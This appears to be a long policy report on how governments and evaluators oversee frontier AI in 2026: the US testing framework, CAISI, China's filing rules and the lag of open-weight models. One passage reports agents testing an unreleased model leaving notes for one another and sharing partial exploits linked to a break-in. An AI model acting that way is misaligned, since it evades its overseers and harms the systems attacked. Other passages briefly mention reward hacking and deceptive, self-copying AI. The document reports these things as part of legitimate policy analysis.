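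The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, gave several agencies 60 days to create classified benchmarks for AI hacking skills. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, which models do well enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered and, if it is, give the government access to it for up to 30 days.

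The order sets this period before the developer shares the model with "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. These partners get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, much as Anthropic's partners did with Claude Mythos Preview in April. The public launch may come weeks later, although press reports often describe the period as 30 days before release. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or permit. An earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*.

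State and European laws use training compute as a proxy for danger, while the order relies on a direct measure of one dangerous ability. A model trained with little compute could therefore fall under the order if it is very good at hacking. Developers can calculate their own training compute, but the order's threshold is secret, so they have to ask to find out whether a model exceeds it. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) adds that the government can widen or narrow the order's scope without telling the public, and questions whether officials might use the early review to win concessions from developers.

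In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. Liu wants federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory to act as independent assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared contracts, and they don't depend on money from AI companies.

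### The August framework

Officials finished the framework by the deadline and went through it on 4 August with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. They hadn't published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

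Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed-weight models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. Axios' sources expect the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems. Officials from several agencies take part, and they asked companies for models as close to release as possible. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, the company keeps detailed logs of who uses it, and the company's own employees have limited access.

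A review just before launch can't reveal much about risks that arose earlier, while the company was using the model internally. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, describes how OpenAI's researchers traced the break-in at Hugging Face to early May, when agents involved in testing an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another. The agents later shared partial exploits. A government review of a nearly finished model would probably have come too late to prevent that.

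### Why open-weight models are left out

The order makes no exception for open-weight models, but the framework reportedly excludes them and disclaims any intention to restrict them after release. The White House declined to comment for Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), so any account of its reasons is partly guesswork.

The most practical reason is that a voluntary scheme works only with companies that want to stay on good terms with Washington. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the scheme "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". He expects officials to deal with Chinese models separately, through rules on access and government purchasing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains it differently, saying the administration seems to fear a closed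 AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition.

Hoefer's point explains why the framework can't cover Moonshot, but not why it leaves out American open-weight developers. They could give the government their weights a month before publishing them. A review then would be even more useful than a review of a closed model, because the developer can't recall the weights once they are published.

American open-weight developers may not benefit from the exclusion either. They avoid a review, but customers may come to prefer closed models that look government-approved. Nolan found that companies working with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials also left most open-source developers out of the preview. On the morning of the meeting, Semafor had warned that companies without a briefing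 could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in.

The secrecy has drawn criticism from people who otherwise disagree about AI policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, wrote that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries about too much regulation, called the process a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan has co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would put a civilian agency in charge. On 9 September a coalition asked Trump to publish the framework (the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). The government could publish the rules on who may apply and still keep the hacking benchmarks secret, for which there is a reasonable case, since companies could otherwise train for them.

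According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering an extension to open-weight models. They don't appear to have announced one since. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of the largest American AI companies signed a separate pact, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which asks companies to have external auditors check their controls. Companies can apparently choose their own auditors and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). The pact doesn't help monitors find developers that never signed it.

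### CAISI's agreements

CAISI's testing agreements, which at least five developers have signed, are separate from the framework. OpenAI and Anthropic signed with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in August 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. The newer agreements give CAISI access to models before release and after deployment, according to JBizNews' *U.S. Government Expands AI Safety Testing to Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* (2026). The agreements are voluntary, so CAISI can't use them to block a launch. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot, Poetiq and Cursor's owner Anysphere don't appear to have such agreements.

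CAISI also has a research agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the first product of that agreement, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI tried it on about 30 leading models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly. The government chose the subject, and Scale AI says it could build similar tests for any other field. Such outside help makes it cheaper to test many models, including those from developers without an agreement.

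CAISI needs the help because it receives only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. It has had no permanent director since the last one resigned. Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", so CAISI is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

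The public may see less of CAISI's work in future. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the June order. CAISI still published results on two Chinese models in July, so the pause either started later or didn't cover them. By November, the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press, though it still publishes draft guidance on testing methods.

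A small developer that wanted to volunteer a model for testing might not know which agency to contact. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's primary contact for testing, but the NSA decides which models the June order covers. In October, Reuters relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). That month Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the Director of National Intelligence (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

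### Evaluators inside the companies

Private evaluators now have some of the deepest access to the leading laboratories. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

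OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. If an open-weight model is likely to match a new ability in four months, a report delayed by two months loses much of its value as a warning to defenders.

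An embedded evaluator can follow a model during development and internal use, when the company can still change its plans. That could fill a gap in the August framework, which calls for models that are almost ready to launch. But the company still decides which evaluators to let in. Shortly before these announcements, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objected that safety claims rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors they select.

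They may also draw skilled testers away from everyone else. METR works inside both companies and had already warned that it might skip some model releases because of limited capacity.

### Three tests after release

For three models from developers outside these arrangements, government testers published their results soon after release:

| Model | Release in 2026 | Test completed | Result published | Time from release to publication |
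|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Late April | Not stated | 1 May | About a week |
| Z.ai GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 8 July | 17 July | 31 days |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | 16 July as a service; weights due by 27 July | Preliminary tests by 23 July | 23 July | 7 days, and 4 days before the weights were due |

CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 nine days before the end of the 31-day period. The K3 result came much faster but covered only hacking. CAISI had taken about as long as it did for K3 to measure V4 Pro in five fields, with V4 Pro's weights available from the start.

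Other evaluators can partly compensate when CAISI publishes nothing about a model, as Japan's AI Safety Institute, Epoch AI and others did when they tested GLM-5.3. But none of them can compare an open-weight model with the NSA's classified results for American models.

### What a late test can still do

Testing an open-weight model is useful even after people have downloaded it, though it can't remove an ability from their copies. Software maintainers can use the results to decide which kinds of flaw to fix first, hosting companies can learn what to look for, and government buyers may find a reason to choose another model. Testers can also return to the same weights months later, without asking the developer, and see how much more the model can do with a better scaffold or further training.

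Early access to closed models also gives officials some warning about open ones. Suppose the NSA gets a closed model on 1 January, trusted partners get it 30 days later, and the public gets it on 1 March. If open-weight models catch up four to seven months after the public launch, as UK AISI's estimates for GLM-5.2 suggest, a similar model will be available for download between July and October. Officials will have known for six to nine months that a model could have such abilities, so a month's delay in testing the open-weight model is short by comparison.

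Voluntary testing can warn officials of a new ability only if the leading companies take part and the ability appears in their models first. A specialised agent from an unknown company could have it first, and officials would then get no warning.

### How evaluators choose, and who gets noticed

CAISI doesn't appear to have published rules for choosing which models to test. The three in the table, and Kimi K2 Thinking before them, were all Chinese, open-weight, general-purpose models that ranked near the top of public benchmarks when they were released. UK AISI picked GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro for its own comparison in July. It makes sense for a testing body with little money and few staff to start with the models most likely to be dangerous and most widely used.

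But this method depends on other people's tests to show which models deserve a closer look, and most of those tests measure general ability. Z.ai had published no hacking scores for GLM-5.2, but its strong general results gave CAISI a good reason to check. A model with average general scores and exceptional hacking skills might never attract attention, especially if its developer reported only the general scores.

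A little-known developer that wants attention can publish its weights with striking scores, submit its system to a public leaderboard, as Poetiq did with ARC Prize, or write to CAISI. Under the June order it could also ask the government whether its model is covered, but the August framework would exclude the model if it is open-weight or not "state-of-the-art".

The ten-person company with the power-station agent would have trouble asking for a review, because the order is about models and the company has built a scaffold around another company's model. It also has little reason to ask, since it would get no licence or certificate and a review might keep its staff away from the product for a month. Officials are more likely to hear about the agent from a worried customer or from the company whose model it uses.

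## China's rules and the safety practices of its AI developers

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot seem to be largely outside American oversight, but they are subject to Chinese rules. A Chinese company has to file with the government before it offers a chatbot to the Chinese public. The tests for that filing mostly cover what the model says, especially about politics. They reveal little about whether the model can break into a computer network, and the results stay private.

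### Who has to file

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They apply to anyone who offers a generative model's output to the public in mainland China. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes almost any chatbot, must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The provider first tests its own service, then sends the CAC's provincial office a report, its test questions and its list of blocked keywords. Officials also test the model.

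China's filing requirement has no compute or revenue threshold, so a start-up that California's law does not cover has to file just as Alibaba does. An app that only calls another company's filed model goes through an easier local registration. Since April 2024, it has also had to show users the model's name and filing number, which Cursor did not at first give its customers. The rule is harder to apply to a company that has retrained the model as heavily as Cursor did.

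The CAC and its local offices publish lists of the services that have filed. Outsiders can use this registration data to study China's AI industry, and ChinAI's *Abandoned?* recommends one such analysis. The lists name products and companies but do not include test scores.

The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public, so using a model internally doesn't trigger a filing. They don't mention releasing weights. On the most natural reading, uploading weights to Hugging Face isn't a service to the Chinese public, so only the developer's chat app needs a filing. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot all run such apps, so the CAC has seen some version of their models, though not necessarily before they released the weights. If the ten-person company with the power-station agent were Chinese, it probably wouldn't have to file, because it sells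 to a dozen businesses rather than to the public.

### What the tests measure

TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, set out the tests in a technical document in February 2024. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, a provider draws 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The questions cover 31 kinds of risk, including subversion, discrimination, copyright infringement and inaccurate answers. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer.

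None of the 31 risks specifically covers exploits, weapons or loss of control. TC260 told providers to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for misuse in malware and in biological or chemical weapons, but it set no pass mark for any of this. A model could therefore meet the numerical requirements and still write exploits on request, as GLM-5.2 did for CAISI.

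Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26* confirms that the Communist Party's definitions of safety make up a substantial part of the CAC's tests. It also shows how foreigners can miss this. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published an English-language paper on the safety of Chinese and Western models that didn't count politically sensitive answers as a risk. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took the paper as evidence that "China cares about the same AI safety risks as us."

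State-backed benchmarks have a similar gap. The government think tank CAICT built a safety benchmark with topics such as "Appeal for power". But the benchmark's early 2025 update gave results only for hallucination (invented facts), according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*. All fifteen models hallucinated more than 10% of the time. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes another state-led benchmark, begun by July 2026, that addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations.

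### Yearly frameworks and a promised law

TC260 has published a broader safety framework every year since 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that the CAC has used these updates to keep its influence without rushing into new binding law. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), research institutes and companies drafted the third version under the CAC's guidance, and it came out on 14 September 2026.

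TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats loss of control as a central concern. The preface describes AI as already showing signs of recursive self-improvement, and calls for vigilance because AI could develop faster than humans can predict or control. It also warns that AI is making cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale. One appendix explains how to grade risks, and another covers managing agents.

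The framework isn't binding, but regulators can use it as a standard when they supervise companies, according to Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). His interviewer notes that the framework also lists prohibited conduct when downloading and using open-source models. The second framework had no legal force either, though Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought it might preview technical standards and possibly regulations.

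China had nearly 200 AI standards by August, according to *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (闫, 2026), but it has no general AI law. A recent revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a passage on AI, but Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that works on AI safety, found no new binding duties for developers in it (*AI Safety in China #23*).

On 3 November 2026 China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, promised to speed up AI legislation and to set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) describes standards that would apply from development onward, which could cover models that the filing rules miss because the public can't use them yet. The law would cover data, computing power, algorithms and important applications. The agency doesn't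 seem to have given a timetable.

Beijing may write separate rules for open-weight models, sorting them into tiers to balance their risks, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. China has introduced export controls on AI, but in October Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* judged that the controls were "not the end of open weight".

### Chinese tests for dangerous abilities

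Some Chinese researchers do test for catastrophic risks. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, applying a framework that the laboratory had written with Concordia AI. The laboratory tested recent models in seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical risks, strategic deception and uncontrolled AI research. Each area had a yellow line that served as an early warning and a red line that marked a risk serious enough to suspend development or deployment.

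In the 2025 assessment, no model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking. For biology and chemistry, the researchers couldn't rule out that most models were already in the yellow zone. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the assessment in February, but even that was four months before GLM-5.2 came out. The 2025 hacking result therefore can't be used to judge the models of late 2026.

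Concordia AI, which runs its own monitoring platform, reported in August 2026 that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

The Shanghai laboratory trains large models, so it has the engineers and equipment to evaluate other developers' models. But in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of July's World Artificial Intelligence Conference, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues found little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand a model before release, or that its findings automatically affect regulators' decisions. It also competes with the companies whose models it might evaluate.

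### What the developers have signed and published

Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and MiniMax joined later. Signatories promised to publish a framework with thresholds at which they would consider severe risks intolerable, and to explain how they would keep their models below those thresholds. DeepSeek and Moonshot aren't on the list of signatories. In December 2024, DeepSeek was one of 17 Chinese companies that signed domestic commitments, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) compares with Seoul's. These include safety teams, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and some transparency, but don't call for companies to publish risk thresholds.

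The promised frameworks have been slow to appear. In a comparison of eight companies, Future of Life Institute (2025) listed frameworks for five American developers and none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. A framework gives outsiders commitments to hold a company to, but it doesn't prove that the company is careful, and the panel for Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) thought the American ones had "weak teeth".

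Evaluation results are also scarce. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including all four of these developers, had released from 2021 to mid-September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the results:

| What the company had disclosed | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
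| The same, available by launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

These percentages probably make the companies look somewhat worse than they are, since the count goes back to 2021 and gives every release equal weight, however far it was from the frontier. But nine results at launch is very few. DeepSeek, for example, published safety tests of R1 in the journal Nature in September 2025, eight months after it made the model available to download.

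MiniMax and Z.ai are both listed in Hong Kong, so they have to publish accounts and describe the main risks to their business. Investors can learn about revenue, research spending and legal problems from these disclosures. The exchange doesn't require a company to report whether its model can write exploits, though a serious incident might affect the share price enough to force an announcement.

### SaferAI's test of GLM-5.2

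The Next Web reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks that have both harmless and harmful uses. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark with it.

GLM-5.2 had refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests, so SaferAI's tasks may have looked more like ordinary security work or research. Because models differ in what they refuse, two models of similar ability can pose very different risks to the public.

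Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, and it didn't answer TechCrunch's questions about SaferAI's findings. When it launched GLM-5.3 two months later, the company said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026). A Concordia AI researcher said Z.ai was the first Chinese laboratory that they knew of to publicly cite safety as its reason for delaying a release of weights.

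Developers may do safety work that they don't publish in a form SemiAnalysis would count. In October, Concordia AI covered Moonshot's curbs on the use of Kimi for cyber offence, a new safety department at ByteDance, and DeepSeek's methods against reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score without properly doing the task. Every company with a public chatbot in China must also have run the tests for its filing, however narrow those tests are.

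### How much do Chinese officials know?

Graylin's contacts close to the regulators said that safety in practice means security and control of information, and that chemical, biological or nuclear misuse gets fairly little attention. Laboratories treated safety mainly as compliance, and loss of control over AI systems was largely absent from their priorities. Several people told Graylin that American chip controls leave developers with less computing power for safety tests. Companies that want more chips have a reason to say this, though testing does compete with training for the same hardware.

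Officials could probably find out more if they wanted to. The planning agency blocked a foreign purchase of the agent company Manus, and the CAC penalised three apps for breaking rules on labelling AI content, according to Agentic Phenomenology's *China AI* (2026), a news digest. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned. Graylin and colleagues relay press reports that officials met major technology companies to discuss restricting overseas access to their most capable models, including some unreleased ones. Officials who have such discussions may well know things about the unreleased models that no foreign tester does.

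But officials can know that a model exists without having measured how well it attacks a network. Graham Webster of Stanford concludes in Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* that officials didn't regard the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. They may have seen private results from hacking tests and accepted the danger, or they may never have asked for any. The second seems more likely for those three models, given what the filing tests cover.

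A guest on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said the Chinese government had moved AI safety much higher on its agenda without deciding its position. By September 2026, Concordia AI had reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and AI-assisted biological risks.

### What foreign testers can learn before a release

No Chinese rule requires a developer to show a model to foreign evaluators. China's closest equivalent to CAISI or UK AISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the country's "self-described counterpart" to those institutes. It is a network of existing organisations, so a foreign tester can talk to its members about methods, but would still need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

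The US and Chinese governments now also have a direct channel for communicating about AI incidents, which the White House announced along with a regular dialogue on AI after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). The channel is useful after something has gone wrong, but it doesn't oblige China to disclose before a model's release that it is unusually good at hacking. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and act on the results, such agreements produce "a channel rather than a process".

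A report from the World Internet Conference, a body close to the CAC, proposed cross-border early warning with shared evaluation tools, as well as emergency procedures for halting a model's deployment, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Several people at the Shanghai conference told Graylin unprompted that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

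Until something like that exists, foreign testers depend mostly on developers that sell access to a model before publishing its weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3 and Z.ai with GLM-5.3. Testers can measure some of the model's abilities during that time, but the developer controls the service and can limit what they try.

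## What the cases imply for the pace of diffusion

In 2026 DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot released models that most evaluators placed four to eight months behind the best public American ones. Even if that lag stays the same, the capability gap can grow, meaning the leading model can do increasingly more than the others available on the same day.

### A steady lag and a growing gap

Suppose the length of task that frontier agents can finish doubles every *d* months, and a follower always has what the frontier had *L* months earlier. The frontier goes through *L*/*d* doublings in that time, so the leading agent can handle tasks longer by a factor of

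2^(*L*/*d*).

METR first estimated a doubling time of seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about its updated figures, puts the doubling time for more recent models at about 3.5 months. The table gives the factor for three lags:

| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 10 months | 2.7 | 5.7 | 7.2 |

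If the doubling time falls from seven months to four, a follower six months behind has to cut its lag to about 3.4 months to keep trailing by the same factor of 1.8.

Faster progress at the frontier brings forward the date when a follower reaches a fixed level of danger. Suppose agents become dangerous once they can finish tasks eight times as long as today's best can, which takes three doublings. The frontier gets there in 21 months if the doubling time is seven months, and in 12 if it is four. A follower six months behind gets there in 27 or 18. Defenders have six months between the two dates either way, but with faster progress they have to be ready nine months sooner. The growing capability gap between the frontier and the follower could help defenders if they have access to the stronger model and attackers don't.

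These factors depend heavily on the doubling time, which is uncertain. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with data from inside two companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times what OpenAI recorded in its own work and 41 times what Google recorded in its own. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If that slower growth is typical, the gap in everyday work is growing more slowly than the table suggests.

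Epoch AI finds that the frontier on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year, so a steady lag in time produces a steady gap in points. At that rate, the average 8-point gap that Epoch AI measured in early 2026 corresponds to a lag of almost seven months. Epoch AI reported a headline lag of only four months, mainly because it counted a statistical tie as catching up.

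### Models that outsiders can't use

The public lag is measured from the day the leader releases its model, but the leader has had the ability for longer. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, notes that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. It also assumes that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would mean that 114 days passed before Anthropic released Fable.

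With a delay like that, a follower six months behind the public frontier is about ten months behind the leader's newest internal model. If task lengths double every four months, that model could handle tasks 5.7 times as long as the follower's can, twice the ratio between the public models.

Internal models also affect estimates of how fast the frontier is moving. METR examined Anthropic's research in October and concluded that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and no other change in pace. Adding the latest internal models raised one estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

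Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that could speed up other developers. Governments would have learned more about the frontier from a full account, but Anthropic evidently thought it would also help rivals catch up.

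### How many developers are close?

A developer is within a year of the public frontier if its best model matches the best model of a year before. For December 2025, the model to match is OpenAI's o1, which scored 142.7 on the ECI. For December 2026, it is GPT-5.2 Pro, at 154.2. Epoch AI's scores run to May 2026, so some of the later evidence comes from elsewhere:

| Developer | Best score by December 2025 | Evidence for December 2026 | Within a year now? |
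|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 154.2 | GPT-5.5 Pro: 159.4 | Yes |
| Google | 153.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 156.6 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 149.9 | Claude Opus 4.7: 156.2 | Yes |
| xAI | 147.4 | Grok 4's 2025 score is now too low | Unclear |
| DeepSeek | 146.5 | V4.1 Flash among the best downloadable models in October | Probably |
| Alibaba | 145.8 | Qwen 3.6 Max: 150.2, before a newer model in July | Probably |
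| Moonshot | 145.6 | Kimi K3: 155.5 (preliminary) | Yes |
| Z.ai | 144.6 | CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2; GLM-5.3 is stronger | Yes |
| Meta | None near the frontier | Muse Spark: 155.1 | Yes |

At least eight developers were within a year of the frontier at the end of 2025. A year later, six clearly are and two more probably are. Alibaba's place in this count depends partly on the company's own claim, reported in The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*, that its July preview was second only to Fable.

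Three other developers outside China could raise the total: Amazon with its Ergo model, the French company Mistral with Large 4, and the American start-up Thinking Machines with Inkling. None of the three models appears to have a comparable index score yet. If all three are within a year of the frontier, the total could reach 11, or 12 if xAI is too.

The number of companies that can train a near-frontier model from scratch has changed little, at least among those with scores. This count leaves out companies like Cursor and Poetiq, which build on such models, and the number of companies that can do that isn't limited in the same way.

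The leaders are close together. The top place on the ECI has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and a model typically keeps it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. But Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to its latest count came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months.

### The case for a shrinking lag

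Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agentic. For each era, they ran the benchmarks that mattered at the time and measured how long open models took to match the first leading closed model. In the first era, open models didn't match GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, more than a year after it came out. In the second, they took 8.5 months to match o1-preview. In the third, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open models take to catch up roughly halves with each era.

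Three eras are a small sample, and the result depends on which model starts each one. With GPT-5.2 as the starting point, the last drop in the lag is from 8.5 months to six, well short of half. A follower that matches the first model of an era may also still be behind the leaders. When GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 in June, Fable 5 had already been out for a week. Cloutier and colleagues still preferred Fable for daily work, although Kimi K3 scored higher on their tests.

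Followers can be fast, though, because training costs keep falling and they can learn from published work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months, with limited public information. Several companies copied o1's approach to reasoning within months, some with much less compute. Just knowing that something can be done helps, because a developer can then focus on a method that is likely to work.

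Better public data helps too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of public recipes and public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given performance 12-fold, and better models reduced it 3.7-fold. Any developer can use these gains, but the result also suggests that a leader with better private data could have an advantage that nobody can copy from its papers. The experiments used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a millionth of DeepSeek V4 Pro's pretraining compute, so the proportions could differ at full scale.

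Distillation gives followers an advantage that leaders can't use in the same way. Epoch AI guesses that it makes training several times more efficient, which would make up for much of a tenfold difference in compute, but probably not all of it.

Followers can also use AI in their own research, as Z.ai and Moonshot already do. As open models improve, even a developer with few engineers can get this kind of help.

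### The case for a growing lag

The leaders have much more compute than the followers. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. Laboratories use most of their compute for experiments, so a developer with more of it can test more ideas as well as train larger models. Some ideas save proportionally more compute in larger training runs, as the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) did. Leaders can also read followers' papers, so published methods help both.

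A follower that understood a new method on release day might still need a three-month training run, during which the leaders would keep improving. If the time followers take to catch up kept halving with each era, as it did in SemiAnalysis's comparison, it would fall to two to three months in the next era, about the length of that run. Followers could catch up faster only by shortening their runs or by training an existing base model further, as Z.ai did for GLM-5.3.

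The November chip rule could widen the difference in compute, since Moonshot reportedly expects to wait twice as long between major releases if it loses its foreign chips. In remarks that Epoch AI quotes, Z.ai's chief, Tang Jie, had already suggested that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening. Chip smuggling, other ways of renting chips and better Chinese chips could all help narrow the difference in compute.

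Leaders can also keep their best models to themselves or sell them only to selected customers. This makes distillation harder and lets leaders use the models for their own research first. In April Epoch AI thought AI's help with research was "maybe noticeable but not game-changing". By November METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and that AI probably explained most of the increase. Followers get AI help too, but usually from weaker models and with fewer chips to run them on.

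nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic explanation for Anthropic's speed-up. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Both companies may have had the same one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, with Anthropic's arriving later. If so, Chinese developers could get it too, and the leaders wouldn't necessarily keep pulling away.

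### The jump in pretraining since early 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published a measurement that companies usually keep secret. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gave the log-perplexity of its base models, and acknowledged that this would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, measures how badly a model predicts text:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ,

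where *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 50%, its log-perplexity is about 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

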